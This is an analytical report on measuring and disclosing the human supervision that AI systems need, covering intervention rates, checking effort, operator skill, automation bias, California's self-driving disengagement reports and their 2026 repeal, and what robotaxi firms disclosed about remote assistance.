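# Should developers disclose how much human supervision their AI systems need?

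## What human supervision of an AI system consists of

Many AI systems work safely, or work at all, only because people supervise them. For example, a driver sits ready to brake, a radiologist reads a scan again after the AI has read it, and a programmer approves commands before an AI agent (a program that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps) runs them. Test scores do not account for this human work. Whether developers should have to disclose it is a question of governance, and answering that question requires a way to describe the work.

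Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that copy drug doses from discharge letters into patients' records. On the same test, each gets 95 letters in 100 right. Program A's mistakes are plausible doses of plausible drugs, so they look just like its correct entries. Only a pharmacist can spot them, and she has to read every letter. Program B marks one letter in ten as doubtful, and all its mistakes are among those. A new clerk can correct them by comparing the entry with the letter. If the hospital handles a thousand letters a day, and checking a letter takes a pharmacist three minutes and a clerk one, program A requires fifty hours of pharmacists' time a day and program B requires an hour and forty minutes of a clerk's.

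Real systems with equal scores can differ in the same way as those in the invented hospital. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on database questions and counted a question as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. Given all the necessary information, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both solved 86.0%. The researchers then removed three to five necessary facts per task and gave the models a tool for asking a simulated colleague. GPT-5.3-Codex found 14.0% of the gaps and solved 5.3% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 found 22.7% and solved 17.3%. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on the benchmark index of the research group Epoch AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch's staff graded them by hand on the group's own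 work, Astra scored 17 points lower, and neither model met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

### The burden and its parts

The supervision burden of a system is the human work that safe use of it takes: interventions, error-catching effort and operator skill.

An intervention is any act by which a person stops, corrects or advises a system while it works, or takes over from it. The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by a stated amount of use, such as miles, tasks or hours.

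Error-catching effort is the work of finding out where the system has gone wrong, and people have to do it whether or not anything turns out to be wrong. It depends on the review share, which is the fraction of outputs that a person must check for the whole arrangement to reach a stated reliability, and on the length of each check:

checking time = number of outputs × review share × time per check

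The review share is 100% for program A and 10% for program B. Hours of checking do not guarantee that errors are caught, so any measure of effort should be reported with a catch rate, the fraction of the system's real errors that its supervisors detect. If the pharmacist finds 40 of program A's 50 daily errors, her catch rate is 80%, and 10 wrong doses a day still enter the records.

Operator skill is what the operator, the person who supervises the system in use, has to know and be able to do.

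In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. In their account, whether an intervention is feasible depends on how often people have to make it and how much time and mental effort it takes, while whether overseers can act at all depends on their expertise and their authority to intervene.

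None of the three parts can substitute for the others. Suppose the hospital's list had two more programs. Program C stops at one letter in five with a simple question, such as whether a smudged word is "daily" or "weekly", and a clerk answers in fifteen seconds. Its entries are otherwise so reliable that the clerk looks over only one letter in fifty. Program D marks a tenth of the letters as doubtful, as program B does, but the questions in those letters are about doses that depend on kidney function, and only a pharmacist can settle them.

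| Program | Interventions per 1,000 letters | Time spent checking | Who can do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 corrections | 50 hours | Pharmacist |
| B | 50 corrections | 1 hour 40 minutes | Clerk |
| C | 200 answers | 20 minutes | Clerk |
| D | 50 corrections | 1 hour 40 minutes | Pharmacist |

A buyer who looked only at interventions would rank program C last, although it takes the least human time of the four, even including the fifty minutes spent answering its questions. The same buyer would see no difference between A and B, although A never asks for help and needs by far the most checking. If the buyer also counted checking time, B and D would still look equal, and the difference between them would appear only when the hospital tried to staff them.

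### Forms of supervision

In the tightest arrangement, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers two versions of this, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The user can either confirm the action or take back control and change its details before anything runs. But people who confirm one prompt after another stop reading them, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss as approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Anthropic and Perplexity both named it as a core weakness in their replies to a US government consultation. In its reply, Microsoft proposed sending people only the high-impact or uncertain actions. That would reduce the number of interventions, but safety would then depend on how well the software identifies those actions.

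A person can instead watch the system run and interrupt it when something looks wrong, as the safety driver in a test car does. A programmer could do the same by reading a coding agent's log as it appears. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely did this. One reason may be that they gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ.

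When a person supervises a system by answering its requests, the system has to stop and ask at the right moments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns against assuming that it will. According to its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a system can register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for passing the case to a person. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 scenarios about when an agent should ask first, every model tested stopped to ask less often when it was acting than when it was only judging a proposed action. A developer who used a questionnaire to measure how often a system asks for help would therefore get too high a figure.

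Some requests are also more useful than others. On the database tasks of Trinh and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found about the same share of the gaps, 59.2% and 61.2%. But only 35.6% of Gemini's questions concerned a real gap, compared with 54.3% of Claude's, so a person answering Gemini would probably have had to answer many more questions for the same benefit. Training seems able to change this. When the researchers trained a smaller model with a reward for well-aimed questions, it got better at both asking questions and finishing the tasks.

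Supervision also includes reviewing finished work, which the developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues talked about most. They found an agent's code slower to read than their own, and felt they had to reread all of it after every fix because the agent might have changed other things too. Reviewers don't always check everything, though. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished checks on every output from checks on samples, and ongoing checks from those that begin only when an affected person requests one.

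Some of the work falls outside all of these forms. The same developers wrote standing instructions for their agents, listed things the agents must never delete, planned with them, and sometimes wrote the hardest piece of code themselves. This work doesn't count as intervention because it happens before the system starts the task, so a system with a low intervention rate may still have needed an hour of unrecorded planning.

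A more familiar way to describe supervision is by levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists all five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. ("Operator" there means a user who does the long-term planning, a narrower sense than the one used here.) Mitchell and colleagues object that treating such a list as a scale of decreasing burden misses the mental work in each role. An approver hears from the agent only occasionally, but has to judge each request as an expert in the task would, while keeping the agent's plan and earlier actions in mind.

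### Developers, deployers and the supervision that people really do

The developer builds the system. The deployer puts it to use and usually employs the operators. In the invented case, the developer is a software firm and the deployer is the hospital. Under the EU's AI Act, as Lauber-Rönsberg explained in her talk, the developer decides which oversight measures the system needs, and the deployer finds people with the competence, training and authority to carry them out. These roles are often less distinct with coding agents, because one person uses the agent for their own purposes and also oversees it.

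The division between developer and deployer matters for disclosure because each knows only part of what determines how much supervision a system needs. The developer can find out where the system makes errors and how hard they are to notice. The deployer knows how many cases an operator handles in an hour and what other work the operator has.

The supervision that safe use requires (needed supervision) can differ from the supervision that users actually carry out (practised supervision). Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many passed them without proper review because management had set targets for volume. Anyone measuring practised supervision there would have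 concluded that the system needed very little. In Poland's job centres between 2014 and 2019, advisers could overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but they were short of time and training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. A low override rate under those conditions is not evidence that the algorithm was right.

People can also do more of the work than an automated system is designed to need from them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She also cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

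Operators' own reports are not enough to establish how carefully they supervise an AI system. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers were often highly confident while missing defects in an agent's code.

### Fading attention and automation bias

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and flight decks, where automation had left people to watch the machine and take over when it failed. She thought people were badly suited to watching. Citing vigilance experiments by Mackworth from 1950, she wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms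 work better, but someone then has to notice when an alarm breaks.

Taking over is harder still. Manual skill decays without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, and by the time they take over, something unusual has probably already gone wrong. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must act at once on an alarm has no time to do this. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. If she is right, operators can need more skill even as they intervene less often, and a developer who reported only the falling intervention rate would give a misleading picture.

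Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on it and on complacency, a related problem in which people monitor a machine too little because other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias leads people to miss problems that the machine failed to point out (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice (errors of commission). Both complacency and bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

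A 2023 study of mammogram reading, summarised by the EDPS, fits that account. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. The EDPS nevertheless recommends training radiologists in the strengths and limits of such tools and showing them how confident the system is. Training may well be useful for other reasons, but the review by Parasuraman and Manzey gives little reason to expect it to remove the bias. A statement that a system needs "a qualified radiologist" therefore doesn't establish what share of the system's errors the radiologist will catch.

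Findings from control rooms may not all carry over to present AI systems. The half-hour limit comes from watching for rare events on a display, and there's no reason to expect the same number for someone reading an agent's code. The general pattern has held up better. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of Bainbridge's work three decades on, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Mitchell and colleagues argue that they now apply to AI agents too, though they describe the evidence as still emerging. At the least, fresh reviewers in a short test with many errors to find are likely to catch a larger share of them than a deployer's reviewers will in the third month of use.

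### Who would use the figures

In this report, a supervision statement is a published account of a system's supervision burden and the conditions under which it was measured. Several groups would find one useful, though they would look at different parts of it.

Buyers would first consider staffing. The hospital needs to know whether program A still saves money once the hospital has paid for fifty pharmacist hours a day, and whether it can find the pharmacists. For these questions, the share of outputs that need review and the time per check are more useful than another point on the test score. Model cards, the short documents that developers publish about their models, already include results like test scores.

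Operators would want to know how much time each check requires. A pharmacist whose employer allows one minute to check each letter, when the program's letters need three, could use the published figure to refuse the quota or the job. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A published figure would make some of these arrangements easier to recognise.

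A regulator decides whether a system may operate and, if so, how many operators it must have, what qualifications they need, and how long they may work at a stretch. There are precedents for asking developers about supervision. California used to collect counts of how often self-driving cars dropped out of autonomous mode, and medical device labels can state who is qualified to use the device.

Investors are interested more narrowly in whether costs will fall as the business grows. If a company needs another reviewer for every ten customers it signs, it is partly a staffing business, and an investor would want to value it accordingly.

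Bystanders did not choose the system, but they could act on knowing how it is supervised. A welfare claimant who knew that nobody had really read her debt notice would have good reason to contest it, and a resident who knew how much a test car relied on its driver could object to the trial. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators faulted both the driver's distraction and Uber's design, which did too little to ensure that she was supervising. People crossing the road could not have told by looking at the car how much it depended on her.

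## Counting interventions: California's disengagement reports

From September 2014 until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to count each time a car dropped out of autonomous mode because something had gone wrong. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the counts on its website every year, along with the miles each company had driven. Dividing a company's count by its miles gives an intervention rate. Probably no other government has collected such rates from so many developers for so long.

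### What companies had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a "disengagement" as a deactivation of autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For cars with nobody in the driver's seat, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. Switching the system off at the end of a shift did not count as a disengagement and did not have to be reported.

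The definition covered both technology failures and safety takeovers, which are different kinds of event. The software often detects its own fault in a technology failure and hands control back to the driver. In a safety takeover, the driver decides the software can't be trusted to handle what is about to happen, and the software may not have detected any problem.

Every manufacturer with a permit to test on public roads had to file a report. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, lists 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver by June 2026, down from a peak of 58. Six had received a permit to test without one. Permits are only for systems meant to do all of the driving, which the engineering body SAE classes as levels 3 to 5. (At level 3, a person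 must still take over when the car signals.) Tesla told the department that the Full Self-Driving feature in its customers' cars was level 2 (driver assistance), so the reports didn't include those customers' corrections, even though they were supervising all the time.

The reporting year ran from 1 December to 30 November. For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, whether a driver was on board, who or what initiated it (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger), and a plain description of the cause. It also reported each vehicle's monthly autonomous miles. The original 2014 rule also required companies to report how long the driver took to resume control after an alert, but the version in force in 2024 did not.

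Cars under a deployment permit, which lets a company run a service for the public, were exempt. The reporting rule was in the article on testing and applied to manufacturers with permission to test, whereas California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as operation outside a testing programme. The exemption mattered little while nearly all driverless cars were test cars. But Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. All permit holders together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. By then, the reports probably left out most of the state's driverless mileage.

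### Google's first report

Google's first report covered 24 September 2014 to 30 November 2015, when its cars drove 424,331 miles in autonomous mode on public roads. Google listed 341 disengagements and attributed 272 to failures of the technology and 69 to safety. The most common cause, with 119 cases, was what Google called a perception discrepancy, in which the car misread its surroundings. Google added that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year and that it considered the vast majority of those switches routine.

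Google's engineers also used a simulator to work out what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in. They concluded that the car would have made contact with something in 13 of the 69 safety cases.

A reader who wants an intervention rate from this report has at least four to choose from:

| What counts as an intervention | Number | Per 100,000 miles | Miles between events |
|---|---|---|---|
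| Any reported disengagement | 341 | 80.4 | 1,244 |
| Technology failure | 272 | 64.1 | 1,560 |
| Safety takeover | 69 | 16.3 | 6,150 |
| Takeover that prevented a predicted contact | 13 | 3.1 | 32,641 |

The highest rate is 26 times the lowest for the same cars on the same roads. If Google had counted every switch out of autonomous mode, the rate would have been many times higher still.

The figure that got the most attention was Google's report that the distance between technology failures rose from 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to 5,318 miles in the last quarter of 2015, a nearly sevenfold improvement. That calculation leaves out all 69 safety takeovers, including the 13 most serious. By Google's account, eight of those 13 came in about 53,000 miles at the end of 2014 and five in about 370,000 miles in 2015, so the distance between them also rose, from about 6,600 miles to 74,000,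 a factor of eleven. With so few events, much of the difference could be due to luck. The count of 13 also depended on Google's own simulator, which nobody outside the company could check.

Which row to use depends on the question. A pedestrian would care about the 13 predicted contacts. Someone planning the test driver's job would need all 341 disengagements, because the driver had to respond to each one without knowing which would turn out to be harmless. None of the four rates includes the driver's monitoring. A person sat ready to take over for all 424,331 miles, so the effort spent watching for errors per mile was the same in the last quarter of 2015 as a year earlier.

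### Why the scores were hard to compare

Companies decided for themselves which takeovers counted as disengagements. The law covered a takeover only if safe operation had required it, and someone at the company had to judge that afterwards. Apple's report for 2018 is the clearest example of how much the count could depend on that judgement. From April 2017 to June 2018, Apple counted almost everything and recorded 76,557 disengagements in 24,604 miles, about three per mile. In July 2018 it began to count only what it called important disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a breach of traffic rules, and by the end of November it had recorded 28 of them in 56,135 miles. The average distance between counted disengagements rose from a third of a mile to 2,005 miles. The software may also have improved over that time, but not enough to explain a six-thousandfold increase.

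The old rule also let a company replay a takeover in a simulator and leave it out of its count if the simulated car managed on its own. That might be a reasonable way to find out which takeovers were necessary, but it made the published count depend on software that differed from company to company.

Routes differed too. A car on a quiet suburban road meets fewer difficulties per mile than one in the middle of San Francisco. The reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not the miles driven on each type, so readers could not correct for this difference by calculating, for example, a company's disengagements per mile of city street.

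The companies also weren't all trying to minimise disengagements. Google wrote in its first report that this was not its aim, and a team testing new software looks for situations the software can't handle. A company that wanted a good score could have repeated an easy route. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that the figures gave no meaningful signal of whether a car was ready for commercial service. Cruise had an obvious interest in the matter, but that doesn't affect whether the objection is valid.

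The most awkward fault for anyone interested in supervision is that miles per disengagement depends on the driver as well as the software. Suppose two companies run identical software for 10,000 miles each, and each company's car gets into four situations that would end in a collision if the driver didn't take over. One company's driver is cautious and takes over 20 times, including in all four of those situations. The other driver waits to see what the car will do, takes over in time in three of the four, and is too late in the last. The first company reports 500 miles per disengagement and the second reports 3,333. A reader who knew only these figures would prefer the second company, although its driver prevented fewer collisions. A driver who watches television, as the Uber driver did in Tempe, has no disengagements to report until the crash.

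The department warned that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or for drawing broad conclusions about what the technology could do. Journalists nevertheless used them to rank companies nearly every year.

### What researchers found in the data

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the response times in the first reports. Test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to resume control, with a similar spread across companies. Response times lengthened as autonomous miles increased, which they interpreted as growing trust in the system. This interpretation fits what Bainbridge wrote about watching reliable machines. The response times are almost the only evidence in the scheme of how well the operators were supervising. Once the department stopped asking for them, nobody could extend the analysis from the reports.

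Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, examined 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over 1,116,605 autonomous miles. They attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceive the road and decide what to do, and concluded that drivers of these cars had to be as alert as drivers of ordinary ones. They calculated that the cars had 15 to 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers, depending on the manufacturer. That comparison is weak because California made test companies report every collision, however slight, while many minor collisions between ordinary cars are never officially recorded.

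The pooled reports average one disengagement every 210 miles, but that figure doesn't describe any of the large contributors. Google's first two reports account for about 95% of the miles and fewer than a tenth of the disengagements. The other companies recorded a disengagement about every 12 miles over the remaining 56,000 miles or so.

The gap between companies widened as more of them joined. *Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) covered 3.7 million test miles from 2014 to 2018 and found rates from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile, a 15,000-fold range. Some of that must reflect real differences in how much help the cars needed, but Apple's change of definition alone covers a large part of the same range, and readers can't separate the two effects using the published figures. *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018), which examined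 the reports for 2014 to 2017, described the data as fragmented and traced several of the shortcomings to the regulations.

### The case for keeping the reports

Defenders of the disengagement reports usually argued that the public had no other regular view of the testing. Companies also had to file collision reports, but only after a crash. Only the disengagement reports showed residents which companies were testing nearby, how many miles they drove and roughly how often a person had to take over.

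Arizona required no such reports. Days after the fatal crash in Tempe in March 2018, *The New York Times* reported from internal documents that Uber had been struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Waymo's figure in California for the previous year was nearly 5,600 miles. The two companies may well have counted interventions differently, so the ratio between their figures doesn't mean much. But even by Uber's definition, its cars needed their drivers to intervene several times in an ordinary hour of driving, and people in Tempe could have known that before the crash if Arizona had required Uber to report it.

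This defence seems right to me as far as absolute figures go, and it fails for league tables.

A resident can use a company's disengagement count, along with its definition of a disengagement, to judge how much that company's cars depend on their drivers, but nobody can safely use the counts to decide which of two companies has the better car.

### The repeal

California ended the reports on 28 April 2026, when it adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles. The draft the California DMV proposed in April 2025 still had a section on disengagements. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the industry collectively opposed "expanding" the requirement. In December 2025, after a round of comments and a public hearing, the DMV published a revised draft without the section.

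California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied that revision, attributes the idea to "stakeholders" who wanted to avoid burdensome over-reporting of routine events. The final statement more specifically cites many comments from industry. Companies had argued that disengagements, immobilised vehicles and system failures all capture similar situations, and that disengagements are the least connected with safety because drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons. The department accepted this and no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of how safely a system drives. It expected the replacements to give a more accurate picture.

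Part of the reasoning relies on an imprecise description of the old rule. The California DMV describes it as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, but the definition in the California Code of Regulations was narrower and required a failure or a safety need. When companies over-reported, it was because they found it hard to tell which deactivations counted, and the department could have tried to make the definition clearer.

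The department was also asking how safely the software drives, which is a different question from how much supervision it needs. A precautionary takeover may reveal little about safety, but it is still work that a person did, and a car that makes its driver nervous ten times a day needs a more attentive driver than one that doesn't. In its press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV promises more transparency and lists the new measures, but does not mention that the disengagement reports have ended.

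### What companies report now

Four measures replace the old count. Collision reports continue separately, and now cover deployed vehicles as well.

| Measure | Test vehicles | Deployed vehicles | Human act counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after a system failure | Monthly, with a test driver | Quarterly, for level 3 | Driver takes over |
| Immobilisations | Monthly, without a driver | Quarterly, for levels 4 and 5 | Someone retrieves or drives the car |
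| Hard braking | Monthly | No regular report | None |
| Autonomous miles | Monthly | Quarterly | None |

The closest successor to the disengagement is the takeover after a system failure. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including cases of degraded performance. Companies must report these takeovers regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened without them, which closes an old loophole. They must also report the time and coordinates.

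But companies still have to decide what a malfunction is. Software can work as its engineers designed it and still misjudge a cyclist. If a company reads the definition narrowly, it doesn't have to report a driver taking over at that moment. Under a narrow reading, Google's first report would still have included the 272 technology failures but could have left out many of the 69 safety takeovers, perhaps including the 13 that prevented a contact. Companies could also read the definition more broadly, because the form's list of causes includes weather and the actions of other road users.

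An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. Counting immobilisations brings deployed robotaxis into regular reporting, which the old scheme never did. According to the California State Assembly, the department had previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news. The definition excludes cars that eventually start moving again by themselves, however long they take. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. Many of those stops might not have counted as immobilisations, because the cars completed their trips.

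Hard braking counts when the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The company must state what object, if any, the system identified as the reason for braking. The Assembly's paper connects the measure with rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the department from 2018 to 2022. The 35 mph threshold excludes much city driving, as San Francisco's default limit is 25 mph. Hard braking is the car's own action, so counting it adds nothing to what is known about the work of supervising the car.

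TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a regulatory notice from the German testing company, gives 28 April 2026 as the date the regulations took effect, and the new reporting duties for test vehicles start 120 days later, on 26 August. The last full year of disengagement reports ended on 30 November 2025. Unless the department made a separate arrangement, there was no regular public count of takeovers for nearly nine months of test driving. For deployed vehicles, the first quarterly reports cover July to September 2026.

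The new reporting sections do not require the department to publish what it receives, but neither did the old section, and the department published anyway. The adopted rules now require companies to supply a redacted version of their submissions that protects confidential business information, and this is the version the public may be able to obtain under the state's records law.

Neither scheme requires companies to report how often remote workers advise a car that goes on driving itself. Under the old rule, such advice didn't count as a disengagement because it involved no deactivation. Under the new one, the California DMV requires a company to describe its remote assistance in its safety case, including what triggers a request and how quickly staff respond. The form for an immobilisation also has a box for whether a remote assistant tried to help.

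## Remote help for driverless cars: the figures companies withhold

Driverless cars have nobody at the wheel, so much of their human supervision is remote. When the software can't resolve a situation, it sends a request to a worker in an operations centre, who may be in another state or on another continent.

A remote assistant gives a car information or advice while the car keeps driving itself, whereas a remote driver controls the car. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, defines a remote driver as someone who does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time, and a remote assistant as someone who helps a car continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. A remote driver must stay with one car while it is moving. An assistant can help one car and then turn to the next, so the workload depends on how often cars need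 help and how long each response takes.

### What happens when a car asks for help

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote workers. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the remote workers' job at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to that of a dispatcher who gives a human driver information and advice. Waymo, which runs the largest of the robotaxi services discussed here, gave a fuller account in its reply.

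Waymo's software requests help when it encounters something ambiguous, and the company's system sends the request to an available worker who has passed a test for that type of request. The worker sends back an answer or a suggested path, on average within "a matter of seconds". Meanwhile, the car remains in control and keeps trying to resolve the question without help. When the advice arrives, the software checks it against current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. After responding, the worker returns to a pool and can receive the next request from any car in the fleet.

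Other companies use variations on this. A Motional car stops, sends a description of the scene and its plan, and waits for a worker to approve the plan or propose another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. If staff can't solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it. May Mobility's workers approve manoeuvres that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour.

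The requests also differ greatly in what they demand of workers. A Waymo worker may only have to check whether the cabin is clean, while a senior group based in the United States deals with collisions, police officers and tow trucks. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, a worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. Counting these requests equally would give a poor measure of the work involved.

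Waymo adds that its cars sometimes request help when the software could confidently proceed alone. The cars therefore receive some help they don't need, and even a published request rate would overstate how much they need by an unknown amount.

Of the seven companies, only Tesla allows its workers to drive its cars remotely. They can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, take direct control. They can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that a worker can move a badly placed car immediately, without waiting for a field crew or a first responder. Waymo's closest equivalent is a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

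### Seven companies and fourteen questions

Markey sent his letters on 3 February 2026 to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked each company fourteen questions, covering the workers' duties, locations, licences, shifts and sobriety, the connection delay, and any crashes to which remote help had contributed (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). One question was how often cars called for assistance, per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions changed what the car was going to do.

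*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's summary of the replies, lists as its first finding that none of the seven companies said how often its cars need remote help.

The companies avoided the question in different ways. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". Tesla skipped the question, and Zoox described its operations without giving a figure. Nuro warned that specific details could create security weaknesses or reveal proprietary information. May Mobility argued that its rate changes too quickly for past results to mean much, and that the companies' rates could mislead because they aren't comparable without a standard definition. As with disengagements, these are good reasons not to rank companies by their rates, but weaker reasons to withhold the figures.

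Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, and that by early 2026 this share had fallen to about 6%. The company presented this as progress, and it probably is, but the percentages don't show how much the total number of interactions changed. Suppose Motional's cars made 100 requests in some period in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the number of other requests stayed at 10, the total for a period of the same length in 2026 would be about 11. If the number of obstacle requests stayed at 90 and the others grew, the total would be 1,500. The second case is far-fetched, but ruling it out would require a count of the requests.

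Waymo went further than the others in describing its rate without stating it. It wrote that improvements in the software had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expected this to continue. It also wrote that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a worker has answered. If so, there are at least three different rates:

- requests that cars send
- requests that workers answer
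- answers that change what the car does

The first could be many times the third, much as Google's count of disengagements was many times its count of predicted contacts. Waymo considers the raw number of requests irrelevant to how well its system performs. That may be right about the driving, but the number does matter to how much human work the system takes. Waymo itself tracks requests by city and time of day to decide how many workers it needs. So it has the figures, but it withholds them as trade secrets, as May Mobility does with its own.

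The companies were much more open about their workers' skill. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days. Waymo recertifies every worker every six months and scores them on the accuracy and speed of their answers. The companies also disclosed some working conditions. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Of the three parts of the supervision burden, the replies describe operator skill fairly well but omit the intervention rate.

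### Delays and licences

Markey asked how long information takes to travel between a car and its helpers. The figures his office and the companies published are one-way delays, in milliseconds.

| Company | Typical delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | None published |
| Nuro | 200 | None published |
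| Tesla | None given | None given |
| Waymo | 150 (US), 250 (Philippines) | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The difference is important. A car travelling at 35 mph covers about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds. If a worker then takes three seconds to understand the scene and reply, the car covers another 47 metres. No remote assistant could prevent a collision on that timescale, and Waymo wrote that its requests are not meant for that. Transmission delay matters much more to a worker who is steering, so the missing figure that ought to cause most concern is Tesla's, even at 10 mph. (Tesla's system does check the quality of the connection before it accepts commands.)

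The senator also asked for more than most of the answers covered. He wanted the time from the car's request until a person began to deal with it, and the time from the person's answer until the car acted. The first would have included any wait for a free worker, which grows when there are too few staff. Waymo's "matter of seconds" is an average, and its transmission figures are medians, so neither shows how long the slowest requests take, which is what mattered in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

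Waymo is the only one of the seven companies that employs remote workers abroad. About half of its remote workers are in two cities in the Philippines, and they must hold a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo trains them in local road rules and gives the most complex tasks only to staff in the United States. The other six companies generally require a US licence, though Motional makes an exception for a few employees who can't get one because of a physical disability. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute, since the rules of the road differ. It also cites Waymo's longer delay from abroad as evidence against the company's claim that physical distance matters less than the layout of the network. Waymo based that claim on its American centres, which have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Both sets of figures can be right,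 and a tenth of a second is small compared with the time a person needs to answer.

### The school bus in Austin

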